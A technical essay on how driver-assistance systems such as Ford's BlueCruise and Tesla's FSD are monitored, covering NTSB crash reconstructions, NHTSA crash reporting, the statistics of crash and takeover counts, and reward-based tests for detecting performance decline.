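| Time before impact | Vehicle ahead, from radar and camera combined |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | Moving vehicle 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right, probably the Genesis |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None |
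| 0.4 s | Stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 s | Stationary vehicle 8 m ahead, confidence 0 |

Emergency braking required a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The camera alone never detected a threat, so the detection at 0.4 s probably came from radar. Full braking from that moment would have reduced the impact speed by only about 10 mph. In the last 0.2 s the car requested a forward collision warning, which has no confidence threshold. The data do not show whether the warning sounded, but it would have been too late.

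The equivalent module in the San Antonio car recorded nothing, so investigators could not tell whether that car's sensors ever detected the Honda. Ford suggested that the crash had cut power to the module, although the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards.

A degradation monitor would have had as little to detect in Philadelphia as in San Antonio. The weather was again clear, and the car's checks for problems such as a blocked camera gave normal readings. Darkness probably added to the design limit by making the stopped cars harder to recognise, and Ford's manual warns that detection of unlit vehicles at night is limited. But a monitor that treated ordinary darkness as degradation would raise an alarm on every night drive, and the cruise control would not have responded to the stopped cars in daylight either.

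Lowering the car's speed would have addressed the design limit more directly. At 45 mph, the work zone's speed limit, the cruise control's restriction would not have applied in Philadelphia, and the NTSB believes the warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help. Ford offers a version of cruise control that follows speed limits, but BlueCruise does not require it, and judging by the car's speed, it was off. Drivers can also set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, which would have allowed 65 mph in this work zone.

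Emergency braking could also improve. When Ford built these cars, the main safety tests had vehicles approach a stationary car at no more than about 50 mph, and the Mach-E did well in them. A US standard that takes effect for most new cars in September 2029 requires emergency braking to prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. At higher speeds, up to 90 mph, the brakes only have to activate.

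Braking could save lives even when it starts too late to prevent a crash. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began to brake 146 feet (45 m) away, the distance a car needs to stop from 62 mph. The NTSB's report cites an analysis of US crash data by Doecke and colleagues (2020), which put the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and less than 1% for one at 39 mph.

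### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB asked Ford to give its new vehicles the same abilities it wants NHTSA to require in all new Level 2 cars, including warning drivers when their short glances away from the road add up and detecting a phone in their line of sight. It also wants every alert to use more than one sense, such as sight and hearing, and the alerts to be spaced to minimize the time drivers spend looking away from the road.

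The request about short looks addresses the San Antonio crash, but it sets no limit or reset time, and the reconstruction above shows that both matter a great deal. The request about phones addresses Philadelphia and may be harder to meet, because a camera on the steering column cannot see the road side of the phone. However, the camera did photograph part of the object in the driver's hand, so software that recognises a hand holding a phone might work without a second camera.

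The NTSB also wants BlueCruise to require that emergency braking stay on and to limit more tightly how far the cruise control can exceed the speed limit. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. Such maximum speeds would be relevant to the gap between 65 and 80 mph, and even more so to BlueCruise's hands-on mode, which works up to 113 mph. The recommendations are not binding, and those to Ford cover only new vehicles.

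Earlier investigations had exposed the weakness of monitoring drivers by the force they apply to the steering wheel. On the trip that ended in a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the car detected force on the wheel for only 25 s of that time. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, another Tesla driver was playing a game on his phone. The NTSB regards Ford's camera as an improvement on relying on the steering wheel alone. The BlueCruise crashes show that a camera system can also miss distraction if a brief glance is enough to prevent a timed alert, or if it classifies looking at a phone as looking at the road.

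### Tesla's visibility alerts

In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating, a degradation alarm was due because glare or airborne matter such as dust had impaired FSD's cameras. Four crashes prompted the agency to open a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars in October 2024. On 18 March 2026 it began an engineering analysis, which covers nine crashes and 3.2 million cars. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), a Reuters report, which lists one fatal crash and two injury crashes among the nine.

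NHTSA reports that any alerts came immediately before the crash but doesn't say how many seconds before, so nobody can place these crashes on the time budget as precisely as the BlueCruise ones. The agency is concerned that drivers did not have adequate time to react. Such an alert counts as a miss here, even though the software eventually detected the problem.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated versions, and is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. If any of those cars had the update, their logs would be more direct evidence of how well it works than Tesla's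 estimate for crashes that happened without it.

An alert matters even when a driver can see fog or low sun, because the driver cannot see whether the software is still working properly. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency asked Tesla whether several public statements matched the system's real abilities. One was Elon Musk's reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, which said that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to take over when visibility falls.

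In the letter, the agency also asks Tesla for most of the terms in the time budget. Tesla must give the time from when an obstruction to visibility first comes into view until the software recognises it (the detection delay), and the time from recognition to an alert (the warning delay). For each crash, it must state how long before impact the last visibility alert came. The agency also requests counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detection software, along with their thresholds. Carmakers rarely publish such figures, which would let researchers compare a monitor in production cars with the experimental ones.

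In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Tesla may have done this because the alert came too often when nothing was wrong. Without the chime, though, drivers could miss the alert even if the system detects a problem early. NHTSA asked why Tesla made the change and requested any tests of whether drivers would still notice the alert and respond. The agency separately asked how Tesla had reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had caused more missed detections.

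The letter mentions an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the letter does not describe the document's contents, so the mention adds little to the technical case for keeping a second type of sensor.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including the one about how long before each crash the last alert came. The August deadline still applied to the questions about general detection delays and the missing chime.

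## What crash reports, insurance claims and takeover counts reveal about a fleet

Regulators, insurers and carmakers count events to learn how often failures like those in the BlueCruise and Tesla crashes happen across a fleet. In this outcome-based monitoring, they judge a driving system by what has already happened on the road, usually expressed as a rate per million miles.

### From deaths to takeovers

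Events in a fleet can be ranked from most to least severe: deaths, injuries, crashes that set off an airbag, insurance claims for minor damage, near misses and hard braking, and takeovers. Deaths are unambiguous and the authorities almost always record them, but a fleet may drive many millions of miles between one death and the next. Takeovers happen every few miles, but they are harder to interpret because a driver may take over to avoid a collision or to take an exit.

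Even reports of fatal crashes can need interpretation. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Texas at more than 70 mph and killed a woman inside. Local authorities first reported that the automation was on. According to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (FSD) by pressing the accelerator all the way down. He said he had passed out. A count of crashes in which FSD was on shortly before impact could include this one, even though the software did not set the speed.

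### How many crashes it takes to detect a change

Suppose a fleet has one crash per million miles and a software update doubles the rate. Over 9 million miles, the carmaker should expect 9 crashes if the update did no harm and 18 if it did. The actual number *X* varies by chance. If crashes are independent and *λ* is the expected number, the probability of exactly *k* crashes is

P(*X* = *k*) = e^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* / *k*!

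If the carmaker investigates at 15 or more crashes, it has a 4% chance of a false alarm (*λ* = 9) and a 79% chance of catching the doubling (*λ* = 18). The same rule would catch a 50% increase only 38% of the time.

The 4% chance of a false alarm applies to each block of 9 million miles. A fleet that drives 225 million miles a year completes 25 blocks, so it would produce about one false alarm a year even if its crash rate never changed. The calculation assumes the carmaker knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a similar amount of driving, it needs data on more crashes to reach the same confidence.

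Deaths take far longer to accumulate, so at an assumed rate of one per 100 million miles, the same test needs 900 million miles. The table compares this with Tesla's rate of major collisions under FSD, which Electrek took from the company's safety page, and with takeover requests in the month-long Super Cruise study.

| Event | Rate | Driving needed to expect nine |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 per 100 million miles (assumed) | 900 million miles |
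| Major collision with FSD on | 1 per 5.3 million miles | 48 million miles |
| Super Cruise takeover request | 1 per 21 miles | 190 miles |

Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports that cars with the company's Hardware 4 computer drove 1.9 billion miles on FSD in North America in 2025. At that pace, 48 million miles take nine days and 900 million take almost six months. A carmaker that updates its software every month or two would replace a version before it could finish counting that version's deaths. If the version had doubled the death rate, 18 people would have died on average over the 900 million miles, nine more than at the old rate.

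A fault that appears only in rare conditions is even harder to detect. Suppose glare affects 1% of miles and an update doubles the crash rate in glare only. If glare was no more dangerous than other conditions before the update, the overall crash rate rises by just 1%, and detecting that rise with similar confidence would take more than 60 billion miles. Counting only glare crashes reduces the requirement to 9 million miles in glare, or 900 million miles in total, but the carmaker must know which crashes and which miles had glare.

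A small test fleet can have a clean record by luck. Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision that the company attributes to the system's performance. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives a rate of one major collision per 2.2 million miles for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as emergency braking. A fleet with that rate would have a 70% chance of driving 793,000 miles without a major collision, and a fleet with twice that rate would still have a 49% chance.

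### The US crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes under Standing General Order 2021-01. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, carmakers must report a Level 2 crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 s before it and if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. They must do so within five days of learning about the crash.

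Until June 2025, a crash also qualified if a vehicle had to be towed away. NHTSA now applies that criterion only to vehicles with higher levels of automation, although the NTSB still listed it in March 2026. Counts from before and after the change therefore cover different sets of crashes.

The future form of NHTSA's crash-reporting order is not settled. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, the agency sought approval for three more years of reporting and said it was planning a rule to make the order permanent. It declined to add near misses or mileage to the reporting requirements. NHTSA regards the order as a way to detect defects early, and says it did not design the order to compare the safety of different systems.

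The totals show why such comparisons would mislead. The NTSB found that Tesla had filed 2,439 reports by December 2025, about 85% of the total. Two other carmakers had filed 99 and 60, and seventeen had filed 31 or fewer each.

Differences in automatic reporting explain part of the gap. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes through telematics, the wireless link between a car and its manufacturer, and its cars account for 95% of all reports that began this way. The NTSB's percentages imply that Tesla filed only about 56% of the remaining reports. Leaving out the telematics reports overcorrects, though, because Tesla would have heard about some of those crashes from owners or lawyers anyway.

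Ford's telematics did not alert the company when an airbag deployed. Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from an online forum post, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. The Philadelphia car had called 911 automatically, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on. Neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help. The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not capture the full extent of Level 2 crashes.

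Missing reports may not be the whole explanation, because deaths are harder to overlook. According to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in the data around the end of 2024. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, pointed out that Tesla has more cars with the technology on the road and more real-time crash data. Without mileage, these counts can't show whether a mile with Tesla's automation on is more dangerous than a mile with Ford's.

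Researchers outside NHTSA also lack details that the agency can see. Carmakers may ask NHTSA to withhold the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla withholds the description in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Journalists have had to identify crashes by matching the remaining details, such as city, time and vehicle, with local news. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported the latest matches in November. The missing software version matters most for outcome-based monitoring, because outsiders need it to compare crashes before and after an update.

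To improve the data, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that qualifies under the order. It also recommended requiring those cars to record when the system was available, when it was on or would not switch on, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults in the automation, emergency braking or driver monitoring. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems in the 30 s before a crash. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a plan to propose a similar requirement.

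These changes would make the crash count more complete but would not supply the mileage. In a 2017 recommendation, the NTSB asked for the miles driven with automation on. It has now closed that recommendation as superseded, and none of the new recommendations covers mileage.

### Insurance claims and police-reported crashes

Researchers can also count every crash or claim among cars that have a partial automation system and compare them with similar cars that do not, without needing to know whether the automation was on. IIHS (2024) described two such studies, both of Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017.

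The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) analyzed claims from insurers that cover 85% of US private passenger vehicles. Claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and emergency braking. ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, brought no further reduction. For BMWs, these claims were 13% lower with warning and braking and 25% lower with adaptive cruise control added, but partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction.

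These results are a weak measure of risk while the automation is on. If 10% of a car's claims come from driving with the automation on, halving the risk in that driving would lower total claims by 5%, and doubling it would raise them by 10%. HLDI's data also include many low-speed collisions on roads where few drivers would use the system, which makes either effect harder to see.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS looked at police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. She counted only the types that partial automation might prevent, and separated crashes on motorways and similar roads from the rest. At first, the Nissan results seemed to show a benefit.

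| Equipment on the Rogue | Front-to-rear crashes, compared with no crash avoidance features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

Lane-departure crash rates were also 44% lower for Rogues with ProPILOT Assist and lane-departure prevention. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. For the BMWs, Cicchino could study only lane departures, because the cars with partial automation also had more advanced emergency braking. She found no significant effect.

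In the studies, buying one of these systems did not measurably reduce crashes beyond what the emergency features achieved. This does not show that the automation was harmless when drivers used it. The cars were five to eleven years old in 2024, so newer systems could do better or worse.

### Carmakers' own crash rates

A carmaker with good telematics can count crashes and miles driven with the automation on. Tesla's rate with FSD is one major collision per 5.3 million miles. The average US driver's rate is one per 660,000 miles, about eight times as high. The rate for manually driven Teslas with active safety features is only about 2.4 times as high as the rate with FSD.

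Tesla's comparison with the average driver is weak. Tesla estimates the national crash rate from crashes in which at least one vehicle had to be towed. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, objects in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla counts its own major collisions mainly by airbag deployments, which leaves out crashes where a vehicle was towed but no airbag deployed. The average US car is also more than 12 years old and lacks many current safety features.

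Tesla replies that the comparison within its own fleet is the most direct, because the same equipment records both FSD and manual driving. But FSD is used more on highways, which made up 63% of FSD miles in 2025, compared with 46% of manual miles in cars with active safety features. In the baseline figures that Koopman examined, major collisions are about three times as frequent off the highway. The difference in roads would therefore make FSD's collision rate look 17% lower even if the software had no effect.

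Tesla avoids this problem in its European evidence by comparing one class of road at a time. Major collisions were still 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD than with manual driving. But Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and calls the results observational associations. The FSD group also contains only cars with Hardware 4, while the manual group appears to include older ones.

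Koopman suspects that FSD drives the easier miles, for example because it may switch off in glare. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the 5 s before the crash, whereas NHTSA's order uses 30 s. So if a driver takes over in glare and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash against manual driving. Crashes that destroy the car's transmitter may not be counted at all. Koopman concludes that we can learn nothing useful from Tesla's figures about whether FSD makes driving safer.

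That verdict is a little too strong for the road-by-road results, because confounding would have to be large to produce a 69% gap. But the Nissan study shows that confounding can be large, since it found a 44% difference in lane-departure crashes even where drivers had little reason to use the automation. Tesla's figures also all measure FSD together with its human supervisor, so a low rate could mean that the software rarely makes dangerous mistakes or that drivers catch most of them.

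GM has claimed no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise, but that excludes crashes for which GM considers neither its system nor its driver at fault. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a pseudonymous article critical of Tesla, counts 950 Tesla crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, and argues that crashes grew faster than miles. City driving also rose from 36% to 42% of FSD's mileage between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026, so a higher overall crash rate could come from harder roads as well as worse software.

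### What a falling takeover count means

Takeovers are frequent enough to reveal a change within days, but their number depends on the driver as well as the car. For a given distance,

takeovers = *p* × *q* + *u*

where *p* is the number of situations in which the driver needs to act, *q* is the share of them in which the driver does act, and *u* is the number of takeovers that safety did not require. The table gives invented figures per 1,000 miles and leaves out *u*.

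| | Driver needs to act | Driver acts | Takeovers | Situations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| After better software | 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 |
| After worse supervision | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |

Takeovers halve in both of the later cases, but the driver misses half as many dangerous situations as before in one and three times as many in the other. Many missed situations will end harmlessly, so crashes may not reveal the difference for a long time.

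How closely drivers supervise can change within a month. In a month-long study of Tesla drivers, escalated attention alerts fell even though drivers were supervising less. A carmaker that judges quality by takeover counts could similarly mistake weaker supervision for better system performance, especially when drivers have come to trust the system.

Unnecessary takeovers also make changes in the total number of takeovers hard to interpret. Most of the switch-offs that Wang and Zhou collected involved ordinary turns, lane changes or stops. If an update makes the car corner more smoothly, drivers may take over less often for comfort, which would lower the total even if the car is just as likely to miss a stopped vehicle.

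Takeovers may fall because the software has improved or because drivers have become less likely to catch its errors. Carmakers can better distinguish the two by combining takeover counts with driver-monitoring data. If takeovers fall while drivers watch the road as much as before, better software is the more likely explanation. This isn't conclusive, because a driver can watch an obstacle and still hit it, as some did on the Volvo track. Carmakers can check more directly by reviewing a random sample of drives without takeovers for errors that the driver let pass.

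### Near misses as substitutes for crashes

Near misses also accumulate quickly, and sensors can count them even when the driver doesn't notice them. Tesla reports 74% to 84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking and 55% to 75% fewer instances of strong sideways acceleration with FSD than in manual driving with active safety features.

Counting near misses is a good substitute for counting crashes only if the share of near misses that become crashes stays steady. If an update halves near misses but triples the share that end in a crash, crashes rise by 50%. Tesla's figures suggest that this share changes when FSD is on, because major collisions fell by less (40% to 69%) than emergency braking did. Depending on how the road classes match up, FSD had between 1.2 and 3.7 times as many major collisions per emergency-braking activation as manual driving. Judging FSD by emergency braking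 alone would overestimate its benefit.

One possible reason is that the automation normally brakes early and gently, which prevents many emergency braking activations but does not help when it fails to see an obstacle. Emergency braking that uses the same cameras may then miss the obstacle too. In both BlueCruise crashes, the car held its speed and lane until impact, so a count of hard braking or swerving would have shown a smooth drive.

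Hard braking can also be the right response, such as when a child is in the road. A count of hard braking would include that response but miss a car that passed within a few centimetres of the child without braking. A better measure would include distance to other road users and closing speed, but it would depend on the same perception system that may have failed.

### Recurring defects, recalls and luck

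Crash reports are most useful when several of them point to the same mechanism. NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility because of four reports filed under its crash-reporting order. Those reports were enough to show that the same failure might be recurring, even without a crash rate. NHTSA lists reports under the order for seven of the nine crashes it later identified, but it suspects that limits in Tesla's data labelling led to under-reporting.

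Tesla reported the fatal crash in that group seven months after it happened, and NHTSA began its engineering analysis almost 28 months after the crash. Even if each step had taken a day, the result could have helped only later drivers, because an outcome-based monitor counts a crash only after it happens.

Outcomes can also help show whether a recall worked. Suppose a fleet had two crashes per million miles before a repair, and the repaired cars then drive 9 million miles. The chance of 11 or fewer crashes is 5% if the repair did nothing and 80% if it halved the crash rate. But a recall often follows an unusually bad period, after which the count would probably have fallen anyway. Drivers may also use the system less after hearing about the recall. A carmaker can avoid both problems by sending the update to a randomly chosen half of the fleet first and comparing the two halves over the same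 weeks, though it would have to justify leaving the other half unrepaired.

Counts of events cannot reveal a danger that has not yet caused one. Every Mach-E with the 65 mph limit on braking for stopped cars was sold with it, and Ford's engineers knew about the limit all along because they had chosen it. But a crash also required a stopped car in the lane and a driver who failed to respond. Suppose such cars meet a stopped vehicle at high speed once every 10 million miles, and drivers avoid nine collisions in ten. After 50 million miles, there would still be a 61% chance that the fleet had had no such collisions.

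## Detecting a decline from the reward signal

A carmaker can score how well the car is driving at every moment and test whether the score has fallen, instead of waiting for crashes or near misses. This reward-based monitoring borrows from reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. After each step, the software receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the software to collect as much reward as possible.

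A driving reward usually adds several terms. The reward in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) has four. The efficiency term rises with the car's speed as a share of the speed limit. The comfort term penalises sharp changes in acceleration and front-wheel angles of 0.30 radians (17°) or more. The other two cover collisions and risks such as coming too close to other vehicles.

An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a commute. A policy is the rule the software uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and it is fixed if the software has stopped learning. *Position* (2026) argues that software should keep learning from its reward after release if it can still measure it. That would complicate monitoring, because a changing policy can raise or lower the reward even when the car and the road stay the same.

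A score can reveal a decline before it causes a crash or even a near miss, because every trip adds evidence. Suppose a car's score for following distance averages 0.80 per trip, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between trips, and a slipping sensor mount lowers the average to 0.77. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has an 80% chance of detecting the drop after 18 trips, or 360 miles if each trip is 20 miles. A crash count needed 9 million miles to detect a doubled crash rate with similar confidence.

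### Why a plain average wastes information

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a test for detecting a decline in rewards when software has a fixed policy and a record of its past rewards. Greenberg and Mannor found that rewards within an episode are far from independent. In HalfCheetah, a simulation in which a two-dimensional robot runs as fast as it can, rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated, and some parts of an episode were much noisier than others. A plain average weights all steps equally, so noise in the erratic steps can hide a fall in rewards in the steady ones.

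Their test first uses reference episodes, recorded when all was well, to estimate the covariance matrix Σ. This table holds the variance of the reward at each step and a measure of how each pair of steps varies together. For a new series of rewards *X*, the test calculates

*s* = **1**ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *X*

where **1** is a column of ones. The result is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the test raises an alarm when *s* falls below a threshold. If the steps are independent, each weight is simply one divided by that step's variance.

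Take a commute with a quiet motorway stretch and a busy city stretch, each of which earns one reward. The two rewards are independent and normally distributed. The motorway reward has a variance of 1, and the city reward has a variance of 100 because traffic there differs so much from day to day. A fault then lowers both by 2 points. At a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of catching the fault after one trip is

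P(alarm) = Φ(−1.645 + fall in the statistic / its standard deviation)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Test | Weights (motorway, city) | Fall in the statistic | Standard deviation | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum or average | 1, 1 | 4 | 10.05 | 11% |
| Weighted | 1, 0.01 | 2.02 | 1.005 | 64% |

The plain average would need 26 trips to match the weighted test on one. Almost all of the improvement comes from giving city driving very little weight.

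Correlation between the two rewards can help further. If it were 0.5, perhaps because bad weather lowers both, the weights would be 1.27 for the motorway reward and −0.05 for the city reward. The negative weight subtracts the weather's effect on the motorway reward, as estimated from the city reward, which raises the chance of an alarm to 71%.

Greenberg and Mannor proved that no test with the same false alarm rate detects a decline better than the weighted test when rewards are jointly normal and the reward at every step falls by the same amount. Without normality, the weighted test still detects a small uniform fall at least as well as the plain average, provided it covers many episodes.

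Real faults may affect only part of an episode, and the partial-degradation test is designed for such cases. It subtracts the normal average from each reward, multiplies the result by Σ⁻¹, and adds up only the lowest values, which in the experiments were the lowest 90% of steps. Dropping the highest values stops a few unusually good steps from cancelling a decline elsewhere.

### Setting the false alarm rate

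A monitor that tests repeatedly has many chances to raise a false alarm. Greenberg and Mannor tested the HalfCheetah robot for a decline 40 times per episode, each time over both a short and a long stretch of recent data. If each of the resulting 4,000 tests in 50 episodes had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be about 200 false alarms even if the robot's performance had not declined.

They set the threshold with a bootstrap, a method that creates artificial data by resampling real data. The procedure is:

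1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference data and join them into a long artificial run.
2. Apply every test that the monitor would make during that run, and record the most alarming result.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Set the threshold so that only 5% of the artificial runs would have raised an alarm.

Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations between rewards within each episode, which drawing single rewards would destroy. The calculation took about 30 minutes on one processor core for each combination of task and test, and it has to run only once, before release.

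If an episode were a half-hour commute, a 5% chance of a false alarm per 50 episodes would mean roughly one false alarm in 500 hours. The camera-image monitor SelfOracle gave about two false alarms per hour at its strictest setting. However, it was meant to warn seconds before a particular failure, while the reward test may take several trips to detect a decline.

### Experiments with simulated robots

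Greenberg and Mannor tried their tests on three standard simulations, none of which involved driving.

| Task | Goal | Reference episodes | Allowed false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Keep a pendulum upright | 3,000 | 5% per 30 episodes |
| HalfCheetah | Run fast | 10,000 | 5% per 50 episodes |
| Humanoid | Walk without falling | 5,000 | 5% per 30 episodes |

The researchers trained software for each task, fixed its policy, and then changed a condition such as gravity, the robot's mass or the pendulum's length. They ran each change 100 times and compared their detection tests with the plain average and two standard statistical tests. False alarm rates stayed close to the 5% target.

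The new tests detected every increase in the penalty for using force, in all three tasks, and every case of random noise added to the pendulum's movements, usually within a few episodes. The standard tests detected few of these changes. In Pendulum, the plain average missed even a tripling of the penalty, because some steps are up to 100,000 times as variable as others.

The penalty results are less impressive than they look, because a fixed policy acts on what it observes, not on the reward. Raising the penalty therefore lowers the score without changing the robot's behaviour. These results show that the test can detect a small, steady fall in a noisy score, but a dirty camera would change what a car does, probably in some situations more than others. The added noise resembles a fault more closely than the penalty does.

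The weighted test failed when the heavily weighted rewards rose slightly while others fell, as happened with a longer pendulum. In the commute example, suppose the camera starts to miss some vehicles, so the car brakes less on the motorway and gains 0.5 points there, but drives too close to others in the city and loses 10. After one trip, the plain average has a 24% chance of raising an alarm, while the weighted test has a 2% chance. This is lower than if nothing had changed, because the small gain on the heavily weighted motorway raises the test's statistic.

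The partial-degradation test handled a similar problem when gravity increased in HalfCheetah, but not the extreme weights in Pendulum. Running it in parallel with the plain average and one of the standard tests worked reasonably well in every case. The bootstrap keeps the overall false alarm rate of the three tests at 5%, although each test becomes slightly less sensitive.

### Later work on rewards, and on vehicles

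In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) disturbed 21 trained policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in eight ways, including sensor noise, motor noise and stronger gravity. An alarm based on average reward over 300 steps detected 44.0% of the 168 disturbances. A monitor that measured how well the robot's observations, actions and their outcomes predicted one another detected 89.3%. Its median delay was about 2,100 steps, compared with 9,200 for the reward alarm.

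This counts against the plain average more than against reward monitoring in general, because Hafez and colleagues did not use the weighted test. They also did not check separately for false alarms. Each trial had about 700 measurements after the disturbance, and the alarm sounded if any of them lay more than three standard deviations from normal. With normally distributed values, about two per trial would do so by chance, so chance may explain some of the detections. The best-performing monitor also combined four measures, any of which could set off the alarm. Individually, the measures caught 69% to 73%.

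In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) monitored two cooperating programs that were still learning, and changed the task after 20,000 episodes. A standard test on the raw rewards detected each of two kinds of change in only one run out of three. Smoothing the rewards first cut the average delay to between 50 and 105 episodes, but the test then raised about 300 false alarms before the change. Their own method raised about 10 false alarms and took about 250 episodes to detect the change. These figures are rough because there were only three runs per change, but driving monitors face the same trade-off between delay and false alarms.

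Reward tests of this kind seem to be rare in driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reviews runtime monitors for driving software, including safety envelopes, checks for unfamiliar input and learned failure predictors, but lists none that tests for a fall in reward. A related design in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses several networks to estimate the future reward of a learned policy and of a simpler baseline policy. The car uses the learned policy only when enough of the networks predict more reward from it. This can prevent a bad action instead of detecting a decline afterwards, but it compares two policies and does not alert a human supervisor that the car's sensors have deteriorated.

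### A missed obstacle costs nothing

The car has to calculate its reward from what its sensors detect. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) points out that when perception misses an object, the system can treat an unsafe situation as safe. The reward then contains the same error. In the San Antonio crash, the Mach-E held a steady speed until impact. If its software had not detected the stopped Honda, a reward based on speed, comfort and distance to other vehicles would have stayed high until the collision.

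Ordinary measures of perception quality can also stay high during a dangerous failure. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a car approaching an intersection fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left, which leads to a collision. The F1-score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are real, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. A safety score that accounts for the missed vehicle falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, but calculating it requires knowing about the vehicle the car missed.

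An independent sensor could supply this knowledge. If radar measured the distance used in the reward, glare in the camera would no longer hide a short gap. Radar would help less in a case like the Philadelphia crash, where radar and camera together detected the stopped car too late.

Reviewing the logs after the drive is more promising, because later frames can correct earlier ones. A stationary car that first appears in the data 15 m ahead was almost certainly there when it was 100 m ahead, so software can recalculate the reward with the stationary car included. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures the severity of such a miss by how hard the automated car would have to brake to avoid the undetected object. Missing a car in another lane would then carry a small penalty, while missing one that left room only for an emergency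 stop would carry a large one. The method uses recordings in which the true positions of objects are known, and a carmaker would have to reconstruct those positions for ordinary drives.

Logs can also show weaknesses in measures that seemed adequate in real time. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) compared three such measures with recorded trajectories and found that all three failed to detect the danger in one scenario. Reviewing logs this way can help a carmaker repair its fleet, but it happens too late to help the driver during the drive.

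### Rewards that omit or misprice danger

Even with perfect perception, a reward can give bad driving a high score. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined rewards from 19 publications on training cars by reinforcement learning. Of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison, seven scored a car that crashes halfway to its destination higher than one that stays parked.

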